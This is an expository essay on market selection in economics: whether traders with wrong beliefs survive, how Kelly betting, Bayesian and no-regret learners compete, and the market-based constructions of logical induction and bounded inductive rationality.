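John Kelly had reached a related result earlier, in a 1956 study of repeated bets at fixed odds. He showed that wealth grows fastest over the long run when each stake maximizes the expected logarithm of wealth, which is now called the *Kelly rule*. For a bet that pays even money and wins 60% of the time, the rule is to stake 20% of one's wealth each time. Staking 40% doubles the expected gain per bet, from 4% to 8% of wealth, but shrinks wealth over the long run. After 500 bets with the expected 300 wins, someone who staked 20% has about 23,600 times her original wealth, and someone who staked 40% has lost about 70% of his.

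With Arrow securities, a trader follows the Kelly rule by dividing her investment among the states in proportion to their true probabilities. Mira does this because she has logarithmic utility and a correct belief. The rule still works in a market, even though the traders' own bets set the odds there, unlike in a casino. Blume and Easley proved in 1992 that if only one trader uses the rule that makes expected wealth share grow fastest, she eventually holds all the wealth and prices reflect her behavior alone. She can achieve this by saving as much as anyone else and investing by the Kelly rule.

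In the same article, they showed that a rational trader who does not follow the rule can lose to someone who is not rational at all. Suppose a trader puts 55% of his investment on wet months out of habit. He owns nearly all the wealth, so the price is about 55 cents. A newcomer knows that the true probability is 60% and has a high tolerance for risk (1/3 on the scale above). She sees a bargain and puts 69% of her investment on wet, which is the best choice for next month's wealth given her tastes. But her bets have a relative entropy of 0.019 and his have 0.005, so if both save the same fraction of their wealth, she loses ground to him on average and can end up with nothing, despite knowing the true probability.

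This is consistent with the later theorem, because the 1992 result compares traders who save at the same rate, while Sandroni lets each trader choose how much to save. A trader's share of wealth depends on both her saving and her bets, so if her bets make her wealth grow too slowly, she can survive only by saving more. In a complete market with bounded income, an equally patient trader with correct beliefs saves enough to survive. For someone who sets a saving rate by habit or policy, such as a fund with a fixed payout, the 1992 result seems the better guide.

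Rabah Amir and colleagues later extended the Kelly rule to ordinary assets, as Blume and Easley report. They studied traders who all reinvest the same fraction of their wealth and divide it among assets without looking at current prices. If a company's shares are expected to pay 30% of all dividends, a trader following the winning rule puts 30% of their investment in those shares.

### When nobody is right

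If the true probability is 0.6 and the closest belief held by any trader is 0.5, a market of equally patient traders will eventually price the "wet" security at 50 cents and keep it there. Blume and Easley (2006), in *The Market Organism*, conclude that the market can be no better informed than its fittest trader. As in Alchian's argument about firms, the winner has to beat only its actual rivals.

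Selection can even make a correct price wrong. Suppose the truth is 0.6, and two equally rich, equally patient logarithmic traders believe 0.3 and 0.9. Their errors cancel, so the first price is exactly 60 cents. But the trader who believes 0.3 has the lower relative entropy, 0.19 compared with 0.31, so he gradually takes all the wealth and the price falls to 30 cents. *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* identifies a general conflict between selection and averaging, in which a market that favors the single most accurate trader loses the accuracy that came from opposite biases canceling out. The paper looks for conditions that preserve this accuracy by letting some traders' beliefs depend on the market consensus.

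If the two errors are equally bad, the price never settles. Suppose the true probability is 0.5 and the two traders believe 0.4 and 0.6. Their survival indices are equal, so neither has an advantage on average, and the log of their wealth ratio wanders like the running total of a fair coin-tossing game. Each trader repeatedly comes close to owning everything and then loses nearly all of it, so the price keeps returning close to both 40 and 60 cents, although the correct price is always 50.

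## How traders with wrong beliefs survive

The survival theorem assumes complete markets, bounded total income and a finite number of traders whose utility is a discounted sum over dates. If any of these assumptions fails, a trader with wrong beliefs may keep his wealth or even end up with everyone else's. He often does this by saving more than better-informed traders, because he expects a return he won't get. Mistaken traders who survive don't always distort prices, and traders can distort prices even as their share of wealth shrinks toward zero.

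### Patience

Mistaken traders can win even when every assumption holds, if they are patient enough to make up for their errors. Tom, who believes that 50% of months are wet, beat Mira, who knows that 60% are, when his monthly discount factor was 0.98 and hers was 0.95. But a monthly factor of 0.95 means that Mira values a pleasure a year away at only 54% of the same pleasure today. With yearly factors of 0.97 for Tom and 0.95 for Mira, and a new outcome to bet on every month, Tom could win only if his belief were within about three percentage points of the truth.

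If Mira's impatience exactly offsets the errors of several rivals, everyone has the same index, but Blume and Easley show that she can still vanish. The traders' relative wealth then depends on a random walk whose number of dimensions is one less than the number of states. With two or three states, the walk keeps returning near its starting point, and Mira regains some wealth each time. With four or more, it eventually moves away and doesn't return. If her rivals' errors surround the truth, some rival does far better than she does whichever direction the walk takes. Prices may then stop coming close to the correct ones, even though Mira knew them and was tied for the highest index.

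### Noise traders and expected returns

A *noise trader* trades on information that is really worthless. Bradford De Long, Andrei Shleifer, Lawrence Summers and Robert Waldmann argued in two articles, from 1990 and 1991, that such traders might not disappear. According to Blume and Easley, the first article showed that noise traders can move prices, and can earn higher expected returns than rational traders because they take more risk. But it fixed the number of noise traders in advance, so it could not show whether they would survive.

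In the second article's model, traders can accumulate wealth. Noise traders underestimate the risk specific to an asset, so they hold too much of it and earn a higher expected return. Most of them fall behind in wealth, but the article claimed that a lucky few get rich fast enough to give the whole group "a rising aggregate share of the economy's wealth".

Blume and Easley object that the article also fixes asset returns in advance, so its traders do not really trade with one another. If noise traders came to own most of the market, prices would reflect their beliefs, and rational traders might profit from that.

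They also object that a high expected return is not the same as fast growth, which is also why the Kelly rule limits how much to stake. In their simplified model, every trader bets repeatedly on a coin of her own. Suppose each coin lands heads 60% of the time, and a dollar placed on the correct side pays $2. A trader who follows the Kelly rule puts 60% of her wealth on heads and the rest on tails. She gains 4% a round on average, and her wealth typically grows by 2% a round. An overconfident trader who puts 80% on heads and the rest on tails multiplies his wealth by 1.6 or 0.4 each round. He gains 12% a round on average, but his wealth typically shrinks by 8% a round.

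After 100 rounds, the overconfident trader's expected wealth is about 84,000 times what he started with. But if his coin lands heads the expected 60 times, he has only 0.02% of his original wealth. About half of the expected wealth comes from the roughly one trader in 77 million whose coin lands heads at least 86 times.

Whether noise traders survive as a group depends on whether their number or time is taken to infinity first. If there are infinitely many of them at every date, some are always lucky enough that the group grows richer than the rational traders. With a fixed number of noise traders, however large, their luck eventually runs out and the group's share goes to zero. Blume and Easley say that taking time to infinity first is right, because real economies are finite.

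They are right about the long run, but a few lucky traders could matter for a while. Among a thousand overconfident traders in the coin example, we can expect at least one to see heads 86% of the time for about the first 35 rounds. Among a million, we can expect at least one to see this for about 75 rounds, which is longer than most people invest if each round is a year.

### When the right bet is not available

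Blume and Easley think a simpler argument for the survival of noise traders has been neglected. In an incomplete market, an informed trader may have no way to bet against a mistaken one. In their example, two traders can save only by buying a single asset, which doubles their money every period. One trader knows this, while the other is sure it triples his money.

Both traders have a discount factor of about 0.35 and risk aversion of 1/2 on the scale where logarithmic utility is 1. With these tastes, a trader saves an eighth of her wealth for each dollar she expects back on a dollar invested. The correct trader expects two dollars, so she saves a quarter. The optimist expects three, so he saves three eighths. They earn the same return on what they save, so his wealth grows 1.5 times as fast as hers. If they start equal in period 1, her share of their combined wealth in period t is

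1/(1 + 1.5^(t − 1)).

This is 50% in period 1, 16% in period 5 and 1.7% in period 11. Given the true return, she prefers to consume more now, so she has not made a mistake. In a version of the example with enough securities to complete the market, the optimist vanishes because the correct trader can bet against the return he expects.

The example is contrived, as its inventors admit, and it depends on how people respond to a higher return. Economists measure this response by the *intertemporal elasticity of substitution*, the percentage by which someone raises later consumption relative to earlier consumption when the return on saving rises by 1%. The traders in the example have an elasticity of 2. If it were 1, they would save the same fraction whatever return they expected. If it were below 1, the optimist would feel rich and save less than the correct trader, so he would vanish instead.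 Who vanishes also varies among incomplete markets. Pablo Beker and Subir Chattopadhyay, whose work Blume and Easley also report, studied a market with only money and one risky asset, and gave an example where the market drives out a patient trader with correct beliefs.

Shleifer and Robert Vishny argued in *The Limits of Arbitrage* (1997) that even if the right security exists, an informed trader may not be able to hold it long enough to profit. Professional traders mostly invest other people's money, and their clients judge them by recent results. Suppose a fund manager knows that a share selling for $12 is worth $10. She borrows shares and sells them, planning to buy them back after the price falls. If optimists first push the price up to $15, her clients see a loss and may withdraw their money, forcing her to buy the shares back at $15. She then loses money even though she was right about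 the share's value, and her purchases push the price further above $10. The survival theorem excludes this problem because its traders invest only their own wealth.

### Growing economies

Attitude to risk drops out of the survival theorem because total income is bounded. The proof needs the fitter trader's marginal utility to stay above zero, and in an economy that grows forever she can consume more and more, so it may not. Blume and Easley derive a new index for traders whose relative risk aversion, written γ, is the same at every level of wealth. If the economy's income grows at a rate g, their condition amounts to comparing

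log(discount factor) − relative entropy of beliefs − γg.

Suppose the economy grows by 2% a year, or about 0.00165 a month in logarithms, and Mira and Tom are equally patient. Tom believes that 55% of months are wet, which adds 0.0051 to his total. If his risk aversion is 1 and Mira's is 5, growth adds 0.0017 to his total and 0.0083 to hers. Tom's total is lower, so he ends up with nearly everything. If he believed that 50% of months are wet, Mira's risk aversion would have to exceed his by more than 12 for him to win.

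Tom overtakes Mira because he saves more, not because she fears gambling. As Blume and Easley point out, the same term appears in an economy with no uncertainty. In this kind of utility function, γ also measures how much a person dislikes uneven consumption over time. Mira expects to be richer later, so she evens out her consumption by consuming more now. In a shrinking economy, the more risk-averse trader would have the advantage.

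If both traders have the same constant γ, growth puts them at the same disadvantage, so the accuracy of their beliefs again decides who survives. Traders with wrong beliefs can still survive if γ changes with wealth, because rich traders then no longer behave like scaled-up versions of poor ones. *Market Selection* (2017), by Leonid Kogan, Stephen Ross, Jiang Wang and Mark Westerfield, shows that the market selection hypothesis holds if either the economy's income or relative risk aversion is bounded, but not much more generally.

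### Separating risk from timing

In the utility functions above, the intertemporal elasticity is 1/γ, so a person who is more averse to risk must also be less willing to postpone consumption. *Recursive preferences*, which Larry Epstein and Stanley Zin developed in the late 1980s, separate risk aversion from willingness to postpone. A person with such preferences first replaces her uncertain future with the guaranteed future she would find equally good, and then weighs that against consumption today. Risk aversion governs the first step and the intertemporal elasticity governs the second.

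*Survival and long-run dynamics with heterogeneous beliefs under recursive preferences* (Borovička, 2011) showed that complete markets may stop favoring accurate beliefs when traders have recursive preferences. It studied two traders with identical preferences in an economy whose income grows at a randomly fluctuating rate. They disagree about average growth and never change their minds. *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics under Recursive Preferences*, a QuantEcon lecture on the version Borovička published in 2020, gives formulas for how fast each trader's wealth grows when one of them owns almost everything. These two extremes determine who survives, because a trader keeps recovering if his wealth grows faster than the other's whenever he is nearly broke.

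Suppose an economy has two traders, and its growth has a standard deviation of 2% a year. One trader is an optimist who overestimates average growth by a tenth of that standard deviation, or 0.2 percentage points. This is a *belief distortion* of 0.1. The other trader estimates average growth correctly, and both have risk aversion 10. They can lend to each other safely or hold a risky asset, which is a claim on the economy's income.

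When the correct trader owns almost everything, she holds all her wealth in the risky asset. She is willing to do this only if the asset returns 0.4 percentage points a year more than a safe loan, a difference called the *risk premium*. The optimist borrows an amount equal to half his wealth and invests 150% of his wealth in the asset. The borrowed half earns the risk premium, which adds 0.2 percentage points a year to his return.

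The larger position also makes his wealth more volatile. Volatility slows compound growth, as it does for a gambler who bets more than the Kelly fraction, and here it lowers his growth rate by 0.025 points.

The remaining channel is *saving*. The optimist expects a better return on his portfolio than the correct trader expects on hers. With an elasticity of 1, this does not affect how much he saves. With an elasticity of 1/10, it makes him spend more, which costs him 0.225 points a year. The full comparison, in percentage points a year, is:

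| Optimist's growth minus correct trader's | Optimist owns almost nothing | Optimist owns almost everything |
|---|---|---|
| Risk premium | +0.200 | +0.100 |
| Volatility | −0.025 | −0.015 |
| Total if elasticity is 1 (no saving effect) | **+0.175** | **+0.085** |
| Saving, if elasticity is 1/10 | −0.225 | −0.135 |
| Total if elasticity is 1/10 | **−0.050** | **−0.050** |

With an elasticity of 1, the optimist gains at both extremes and ends up with almost everything. With an elasticity of 1/10, the ordinary case where the elasticity is 1/γ, the trader with correct beliefs does instead. QuantEcon reports these results as *boundary drifts*, the totals multiplied by risk aversion. The drifts are 0.0175 and 0.0085 in the first case, and −0.005 at both extremes in the second.

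The optimist's error helps him because it offsets his caution. When the correct trader sets prices, the Kelly rule, which maximizes the growth rate of wealth, recommends investing ten times one's wealth in the risky asset. Someone with risk aversion 10 finds that far too risky and invests only her own wealth. The optimist is just as cautious, but his optimistic forecast moves him a little closer to the Kelly portfolio. Dindo (2019), in *Survival in Speculative Markets*, describes the same effect using *effective beliefs*, the beliefs that would lead a trader with logarithmic utility to choose the same portfolio. A very cautious trader who knows the truth can have less accurate effective beliefs than an equally cautious optimist.

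Both traders can survive, as they do when risk aversion is 5 and the elasticity is 2/3. When the optimist owns almost everything, he has bid up the risky asset until its true premium is zero. He then has no advantage left, so the trader with correct beliefs gains on him. Once she owns almost everything, the premium is back and he gains on her. QuantEcon proves that both can survive only if risk aversion is greater than 1 divided by the elasticity. If it is less, in some cases whoever gets ahead early is likely to take over. Pessimists have a harder time surviving than optimists because they usually give up the risk premium, although some survive by betting heavily against the economy and saving what they expect to win.

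How much this weakens the market selection hypothesis depends on people's preferences. Borovička notes that both traders survive under preferences that asset-pricing researchers consider plausible. Dindo finds that disagreement can last if one trader's preferences differ even slightly from the case where the elasticity is 1/γ. But selection is very slow in either direction. At 0.175 percentage points a year, the optimist needs about 400 years to double his wealth relative to the correct trader's. Even in the ordinary case, QuantEcon calculates that if the two start with equal wealth, the optimist still has a 24% chance of being richer after 200 periods.

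### Correct prices without correct traders

In *Market selection in large economies*, Massari (2019) constructs a complete market in which the traders with correct beliefs vanish but prices still become correct. An urn starts with one red ball and one white ball. Each period, someone draws a ball at random and returns it with another of the same color, and traders bet on the color of the next draw. If the first ball drawn is red, the chance of red rises from 1/2 to 2/3. The fraction of red balls eventually settles at a value that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

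Skilled traders see the urn before every draw, so they always know the correct probability of red. Unskilled traders each believe in a fixed probability, and together their beliefs cover every value from 0 to 1. They are all wrong, because the true probability keeps changing. But if the urn settles at 70% red, the unskilled traders whose fixed probability was very close to 70% will have made excellent bets by luck. Wealth within the unskilled group moves toward them, so the group as a whole bets as if it had correct beliefs.

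Saving then determines which group survives. Each unskilled trader thinks the market has mispriced the securities and expects to profit. If risk aversion is below 1, so that the elasticity is above 1, this expectation makes the unskilled save more than the skilled, and the skilled vanish. When risk aversion is 1/2, Massari's formula implies that the ratio of the skilled group's consumption to the unskilled group's falls roughly as one over the square root of the number of draws, so cutting the ratio to a tenth takes a hundred times as many draws. In the end the lucky traders set the price at 70 cents, which is correct.

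This failure affects only which traders survive, and it requires a continuum of different beliefs. With finitely many beliefs, the chance that a mistaken trader stays as accurate as one with correct beliefs forever is zero, so the survival theorem applies. Massari's result gives reason to doubt that correct prices imply skilled traders, because an investor who got rich in this market may have known nothing about the urn.

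Traders with unusual preferences can also survive without affecting prices. Blume and Easley report Scott Condie's study of *ambiguity-averse* traders, who consider a set of probabilities and prepare for the worst one. If total income is certain, such a trader can refuse to bet and keep her wealth, while traders with correct beliefs set the prices. But when total income is risky, avoiding risk means giving up the premium for bearing it, and she vanishes in competition with traders who have correct beliefs.

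Prices can also stay wrong after the mistaken traders have vanished. Massari attributes this result to *The Price Impact and Survival of Irrational Traders* (2006), by Kogan, Ross, Wang and Westerfield, and to later work by others. The traders in these models consume only at the end, and the lasting errors are in the prices of securities that pay off only in extremely unlikely events.

A market can price ordinary risks almost correctly while badly mispricing disasters. Suppose traders have logarithmic utility, so that prices equal their average belief weighted by wealth. A flood has a probability of 1 in 10,000, but a trader with 1% of all wealth thinks the probability is 10%. If everyone else is right, the average belief is about 0.0011, so flood insurance costs 11 times what it should. If the same trader instead believed that 50% of months were wet when the truth was 60%, he would move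 the price of a security paying $1 in a wet month by only a tenth of a cent. As his wealth shrinks, the price of insurance against any given event approaches the correct one, but he can still distort prices for rarer events.

### Traders who keep losing

These models all start with a fixed set of traders, but new traders enter real markets every day, many with money they earned elsewhere. Taiwan offers unusually good evidence on how they fare. Brad Barber, Yi-Tsung Lee, Yu-Jane Liu and Terrance Odean used data from 1992 to 2006 to study people there who bought and sold the same shares within a day. In *The Cross-Section of Speculator Skill* (2014), they estimated that less than 1% of these day traders could reliably profit after fees.

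In *Learning, Fast or Slow* (2020), the same researchers and Ke Zhang found that unprofitable day traders were more likely to quit than profitable ones, as a selection argument predicts. But many kept trading after long experience of losses, and day traders as a group lost money. This is evidence that selection is weak among individuals, but it doesn't show that their mistakes distort prices. It also doesn't test the survival theorem directly, because someone with a salary can use part of it to replace her trading losses every year.

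*Persistence of Bounded Rationality in Financial Markets* (Zhang, 2026) proposes a different reason why bad traders survive. It divides the market into disciplined traders and heuristic traders, who follow emotions, rules of thumb or trends. Each type's share grows when that type does better than average, as in the replicator dynamics. Disciplined traders do better when there are more heuristic traders, because they profit from the mispricing that heuristic traders cause. Heuristic traders also do better when there are more disciplined traders, who make it easier to trade and keep prices closer to their true values.

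In Zhang's numerical example, disciplined traders grow at a rate of 1.6 − x and heuristic traders at 1 + 0.6x, where x is the share of traders who are disciplined. The rates are equal when x is 37.5%. Disciplined traders gain share below that level and lose it above, so the market settles there from any mixed starting point. Making disciplined trading cheaper raises this share, but heuristic traders disappear only if disciplined trading becomes cheaper than theirs by at least 0.6. If each type instead harms the other, the market can move toward either type, depending on where it starts.

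The result depends on strong assumptions. Zhang holds each type's costs constant and assumes that its growth rate changes linearly with the other type's share. The model contains no prices, and he does not test it against data. Disciplined traders in the model also profit from mispricing, but Zhang does not specify who pays for that profit. If heuristic traders paid for it in the example, their growth rate would fall to 1 − 0.4x. Disciplined traders would then grow faster at every share below 100%, and heuristic traders would disappear.

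## Which way of learning survives competition

Most of the mistaken traders above keep the same beliefs for life, but a trader who keeps losing money may revise hers. If two equally patient traders in a complete market both learn the truth, their survival indices are equal in the long run, so the survival theorem doesn't determine which one survives. Survival then depends on how much each loses while still learning.

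A trader who learns by Bayes' rule starts with a *prior*, the probabilities she gives to different models of the world before she sees any evidence. Blume and Easley show that any rule for forecasting the next state from past states is equivalent to Bayesian updating from some prior, so we can infer little about a trader's forecasts from the fact that she is Bayesian. Her survival therefore depends on what her prior contains.

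### The cost of estimating more

Suppose each month is wet, dry or snowy, with fixed probabilities. Nora knows that 10% of months are snowy and has to estimate only how often months are wet. Paul has to estimate both frequencies. Neither has ruled out the truth, so both eventually learn it. Yet Blume and Easley's result implies that Paul vanishes, because he has more parameters to estimate.

After t months, an estimate is typically off by an amount proportional to 1/√t. As with Tom's mistake, halving an error cuts its cost to about a quarter, so the cost is proportional to 1/t. It comes to about 1/(2t) a month for each parameter, which adds up to about ½ log t over the first t months. A trader who has to estimate d parameters therefore falls behind someone who knew the truth all along by about

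(d/2) log t

in log wealth, plus a random amount that does not grow. Since d is 1 for Nora and 2 for Paul, her wealth relative to his grows like the square root of t. If each starts with a uniform prior, she is typically about 4.5 times as rich as he is after 100 months and 45 times as rich after 10,000.

The survival index does not reflect this difference because it measures the average loss per month, and (log t)/t goes to zero. But Paul's total loss relative to Nora grows without limit. His flexibility would help him if she were wrong about the snow, because her monthly loss would then never shrink to zero.

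### Regret decides who survives

Computer scientists often study a different kind of learner, the *no-regret learner*, whose average regret per round goes to zero against any sequence of events. It needs no prior, and this guarantee holds even if the weather doesn't follow fixed probabilities. In *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents*, David Easley, Yoav Kolumbus and Éva Tardos put such learners into a complete market with Bayesians.

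Regret here is the difference in log wealth between the best constant division of money between the securities and the agent's own strategy. If 57 of 100 months were wet, the best division in hindsight was 57% on wet. Even Mira, who knows that the true probability is 60%, has some regret. With two states, her regret averages about 0.5, however many months pass.

All the traders in a market experience the same weather, so they share the same benchmark, and it cancels when we compare them:

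log(A's wealth ÷ B's wealth) = B's regret − A's regret + log(initial wealth ratio).

This holds at every date. A learner therefore survives if and only if its regret never exceeds any competitor's by more than some constant.

Low average regret does not guarantee survival. If a learner's total regret after T months is log T, its average regret after 10,000 months is only 0.0009 a month, but its wealth relative to a competitor whose total regret stays constant has fallen by a factor of 10,000. A learner with total regret of 2 log T will see its share of wealth shrink toward zero even against a competitor with total regret of log T.

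A Bayesian whose prior contains a finite list of models, including the true one, has constant expected regret. Suppose Vera thinks the probability of a wet month is 0.5, 0.6 or 0.7, and considers each equally likely. If she always bets in proportion to her current beliefs, she does exactly as well as if she had divided her money equally among three managers who each bet on a different one of these models forever. The manager with the correct model starts with a third of her money, so she always has at least a third of what she would have if she had known the truth from the start. Her regret therefore exceeds Mira's by at most log 3, or about 1.1. Any learner whose regret grows without limit vanishes in competition with her.

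If Vera added a fourth model to her list, the correct manager would start with a quarter of her money instead of a third, so in the long run she would have three quarters of the wealth she would otherwise have had. An extra model costs her a fixed fraction of her wealth, but if she had an extra parameter to estimate, her wealth would eventually shrink to almost nothing relative to that of a competitor who didn't need to estimate it.

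This also explains why no-regret learners lose to her. One standard no-regret rule invests exactly like a Bayesian with a uniform prior over every possible set of probabilities. Such a learner can adapt whatever the true probabilities are, but it has to estimate every parameter, so its regret grows like log T.

### Almost the right prior

Vera's advantage disappears if the truth is missing from her list. Suppose the true probability of a wet month is 0.7, and a Bayesian considers only 0.8, 0.9 and 0.3. His beliefs converge to 0.8, the model closest to the truth in relative entropy. He then loses an average of 0.028 a month in log wealth relative to someone who knows the truth. His regret grows in proportion to time, while a no-regret learner's grows more slowly than that, so his share of their combined wealth shrinks towards zero.

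He could have forecast exactly 0.7 by keeping 80% of his weight on the first model and 20% on the last. But Bayes' rule assumes one model on the list is true, so his weight on a single wrong model approaches 100%.

A small mistake can take a long time to matter. If an investor's closest model is off by ε, he loses at least 2ε² a month. Easley and colleagues use this to bound how long he can expect to hold more than half the wealth. The bound is proportional to 1/ε² if his competitor's regret is constant, 1/ε³ if it is log T after T months, and 1/ε⁴ if it is √T. Halving his error multiplies these bounds by 4, 8 and 16. The 1/ε³ bound seems loose, since solving log T = 2ε²T gives a time that grows only like (1/ε²) log(1/ε).

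They also simulated a million rounds of competition between this Bayesian and a no-regret learner that chose among 0.7, 0.9 and 0.3. The Bayesian held half the wealth about half the time during the first 10,000 rounds. Over the last 500,000 rounds, the no-regret learner held almost all the wealth almost all the time. It had an unfair advantage because its list contained the truth, but the theorem also covers learners that start with no list. When both learners used the same list and it contained the truth, the Bayesian won.

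### Almost the right updating

A Bayesian can also fail even if the truth is among her hypotheses, because she may update imprecisely. Suppose that each month, with equal probability, she gives new evidence 10% too much weight and old evidence 10% too little, or the reverse. Her errors average zero, but they compound, so two opposite errors multiply the weight of old evidence by 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99. After about 138 months, old evidence typically has half its proper weight.

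Evidence for the truth therefore can't accumulate without limit, and her beliefs keep shifting with the recent weather. Easley and colleagues prove that her regret grows in proportion to time, however small the errors are. But the effect can be very weak. With errors of 1%, old evidence takes about 13,900 months to lose half its weight. The evidence she retains would usually favor the truth by enormous odds, so she might lose wealth too slowly for anyone to notice.

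In this market, a Bayesian who follows the ideal procedure exactly is guaranteed to survive, but one who makes small errors can be ruined. The imperfect Bayesian can even lose to a learner that began with no knowledge of the weather. Small errors can be this damaging because they recur every round and wealth compounds. This weakens a common defense of rational models, which Enke also used, that real agents come close to the ideal.

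Easley and colleagues point out that slow learners may do fine where payoffs don't compound. A slow learner that sets prices for an online shop may earn less than its rivals every day and still stay in business.

### Two repairs

Easley and colleagues propose two ways to make Bayesian learning more robust. The first is for a world that changes. Suppose 75% of months are wet for the first 200 months, and 25% are wet after that. A Bayesian who considers both possibilities becomes so sure of the first that she needs about another 200 months to change her mind. Easley and colleagues add 1/t² to the weight of every model after each update, then rescale the weights to sum to one. After 200 months, the second model still has a weight of at least about 1 in 80,000, so she changes her mind in about 20 months.

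These additions shrink fast enough that, with high probability, her regret stays constant if the world never changes. If it changes a fixed number of times, her regret grows like log T, as long as each new truth is already on her list.

The second repair is for a list that may not contain the truth. The learner invests like a Bayesian while simulating a no-regret learner, and permanently switches to the no-regret rule if the Bayesian rule falls too far behind. The threshold for switching grows slightly faster than √t, so bad luck rarely triggers a switch. If the truth is on her list, she switches with probability at most 1/T over T rounds, and her expected regret stays constant. If the truth is missing, her regret is at most about √T, ignoring logarithmic factors.

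That guarantee may help little in a market. In the simulation where the Bayesian's closest model was 0.8, the formula for the threshold implies that he would switch only after about 560,000 rounds. By then, a rival who had used the no-regret rule from the start could be richer by a factor with more than 6,800 digits. The Bayesian would stop falling further behind after the switch, so he could technically survive, but with almost none of the wealth.

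### Beliefs as market prices

All these learners can work out whatever follows from their beliefs, but a bounded agent may be unsure of something that no observation would settle, such as whether the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Probability theory does not allow such doubt. If the digit is a 7, this follows logically from any statement, including 1 + 1 = 2. A claim must be at least as probable as any statement that implies it, so an ideal Bayesian would have to be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2.

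Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, address this problem with an algorithm whose beliefs are prices in an imaginary market. Each mathematical sentence has a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true, so a price of 30 cents represents 30% confidence that it is true. A slow process proves theorems one after another. The traders in this market are computer programs that run in *polynomial time*, meaning that their daily running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days so far. The prices form a *logical inductor* if no such program can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

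Suppose the price of a share in "the nth digit of π is a 7" stayed at 20 cents for every large n. If a tenth of the digits are 7s, a program could sell all these shares at an average profit of 10 cents each, so its total profit would grow without limit. A logical inductor's prices must therefore approach 10 cents, as long as no efficient program can predict the digits. Similarly, if the prices of two equivalent sentences stayed different, a program could profit by buying the cheaper share and selling the other.

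The algorithm combines the trades of more and more programs into those of one large trader, and each day it looks for prices at which this trader has nothing to gain. Such prices might not exist if programs could change their trades abruptly. For example, a sentence could be true if and only if its own price is below 50 cents. A program that buys this sentence below 50 cents and sells it otherwise would trade at every price. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require each program's trades to change continuously with prices. A program that buys at one price and sells at another must then do neither at some price in between.

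In Blume and Easley's market, informed traders correct prices by getting rich, whereas this algorithm sets prices so that traders can't get rich. Its beliefs become logically consistent as time goes to infinity. It also learns many patterns among mathematical statements long before the slow process proves those statements.

### Choices as an auction

Logical induction produces beliefs but does not choose actions. When an option's value depends on the agent's own choice, even a perfect reasoner may be unable to both know what it will do and choose the better option. Suppose an agent can take either 50 cents or a box, which contains $1 if the agent's program, run on this same problem, takes the 50 cents, and is empty otherwise. If the agent knows it will take the 50 cents, the box is worth more, and if it knows it will take the box, the 50 cents is worth more.

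Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, avoid this problem by judging advice by its results. Their agent faces a long series of decisions with rewards between 0 and 1. Each time, it chooses an option and estimates its reward. It draws on a set of *hypotheses*, programs that each recommend an option and predict its reward. They call this prediction a promise. The agent is rational in their sense if it meets two conditions:

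- In the limit, its estimates do not exceed its actual rewards on average.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must keep testing it by following its recommendations. In those tests, the hypothesis's promises must exceed the rewards by a total that grows without limit.

An auction among the hypotheses can produce such an agent. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or all its wealth if it has less than that. The agent follows the highest bidder and uses the winning bid as its estimate of the reward. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance each round, such as 1/(n × i²) for the ith hypothesis in round n.

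Suppose each decision is between a sure reward of 0.6 and a reward equal to a distant binary digit of π, which is 0 or 1. The first hypothesis recommends the sure option and promises 0.6. Whenever it wins, it pays 0.6 and receives 0.6, so it never loses wealth. The second recommends the digit and promises 0.9. To win, it must bid at least 0.6 for a reward that averages 0.5, so it loses at least 0.1 per win on average. Its allowance over the first million rounds totals 3.6, so it can expect to win at most about 36 times. The agent never stops testing it, because the total allowance grows without limit, but the tests become less and less frequent.

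Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if some option always pays at least a certain amount, and an efficient program can identify both the option and the amount, the agent's average reward is at least that high in the limit. The same holds for the average payoff of an option that looks random to the agent. In the box example, the agent learns to take the 50 cents almost every time.

The agent needs more computing power than the hypotheses it evaluates. If a hypothesis had enough time to compute the agent's choice, it could always recommend a different option and predict the maximum reward for it. The agent would never take that option, so it would never test the prediction. Oesterheld and colleagues show that the agent needs only slightly more time than the hypotheses. But the agent's guarantees cover only strategies simpler than the agent itself, much as a market can be no better informed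 than its fittest trader.

### Reward without low regret

Oesterheld and colleagues reject regret as a standard because an agent can sometimes lower its regret by earning less. Suppose a machine knows the probability p that an agent will choose the first of two boxes. It puts 1/4 + p/2 in the first box and p/4 more in the second. An agent that always takes the first box gets 3/4 but has regret, because the second box contains 1. If the agent always takes the second box, both boxes contain 1/4, so it earns less but has no regret.

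Two of Oesterheld and colleagues' agents can learn to cooperate with each other in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Cooperating is strictly dominated in this game, meaning that each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. No-regret learners end up defecting. The agents' cooperation shows that selecting advice by the rewards it actually brings need not eliminate dominated strategies. But the proof uses agents built to punish each other's experiments, so it shows that cooperation is possible, not that it is likely.

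### No deadline

Neither construction has a useful bound on how long it takes to work. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical", and Oesterheld and colleagues acknowledge that their agents behave reasonably only in the limit. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) adds that the theory of logical inductors gives no effective estimate of how much computation a reasoner needs for a given task.

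Changing a finite number of a logical inductor's prices does not affect whether it meets its criterion. The same is true of an agent's choices under Oesterheld and colleagues' criterion for rationality, so an agent could choose at random for its first billion decisions and still count as rational.

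## Natural selection among strategies and among ways of choosing

The learners above all weigh evidence in some way, but natural selection also works on organisms that don't, such as plants. A way of scattering seeds becomes more common if it passes from plants to their offspring and leaves more descendants than other ways. Theorists have studied how this process affects strategies in games, where an animal's success depends on what others do, and how it affects ways of choosing, such as caution about risk.

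### Why dominated strategies die out

Suppose offspring copy their parents' strategies. Let xᵢ be the share of a large population that plays strategy i, πᵢ the strategy's payoff (here, its rate of reproduction) given the current mix, and π̄ the population's average payoff. The replicator dynamics are then

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(πᵢ − π̄).

Dividing by xᵢ shows that the logarithm of xᵢ grows at the rate πᵢ − π̄. If we subtract the same expression for another strategy j, the average cancels:

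d/dt log(xᵢ/xⱼ) = πᵢ − πⱼ.

Prices canceled in the same way when we compared Mira's wealth with Tom's.

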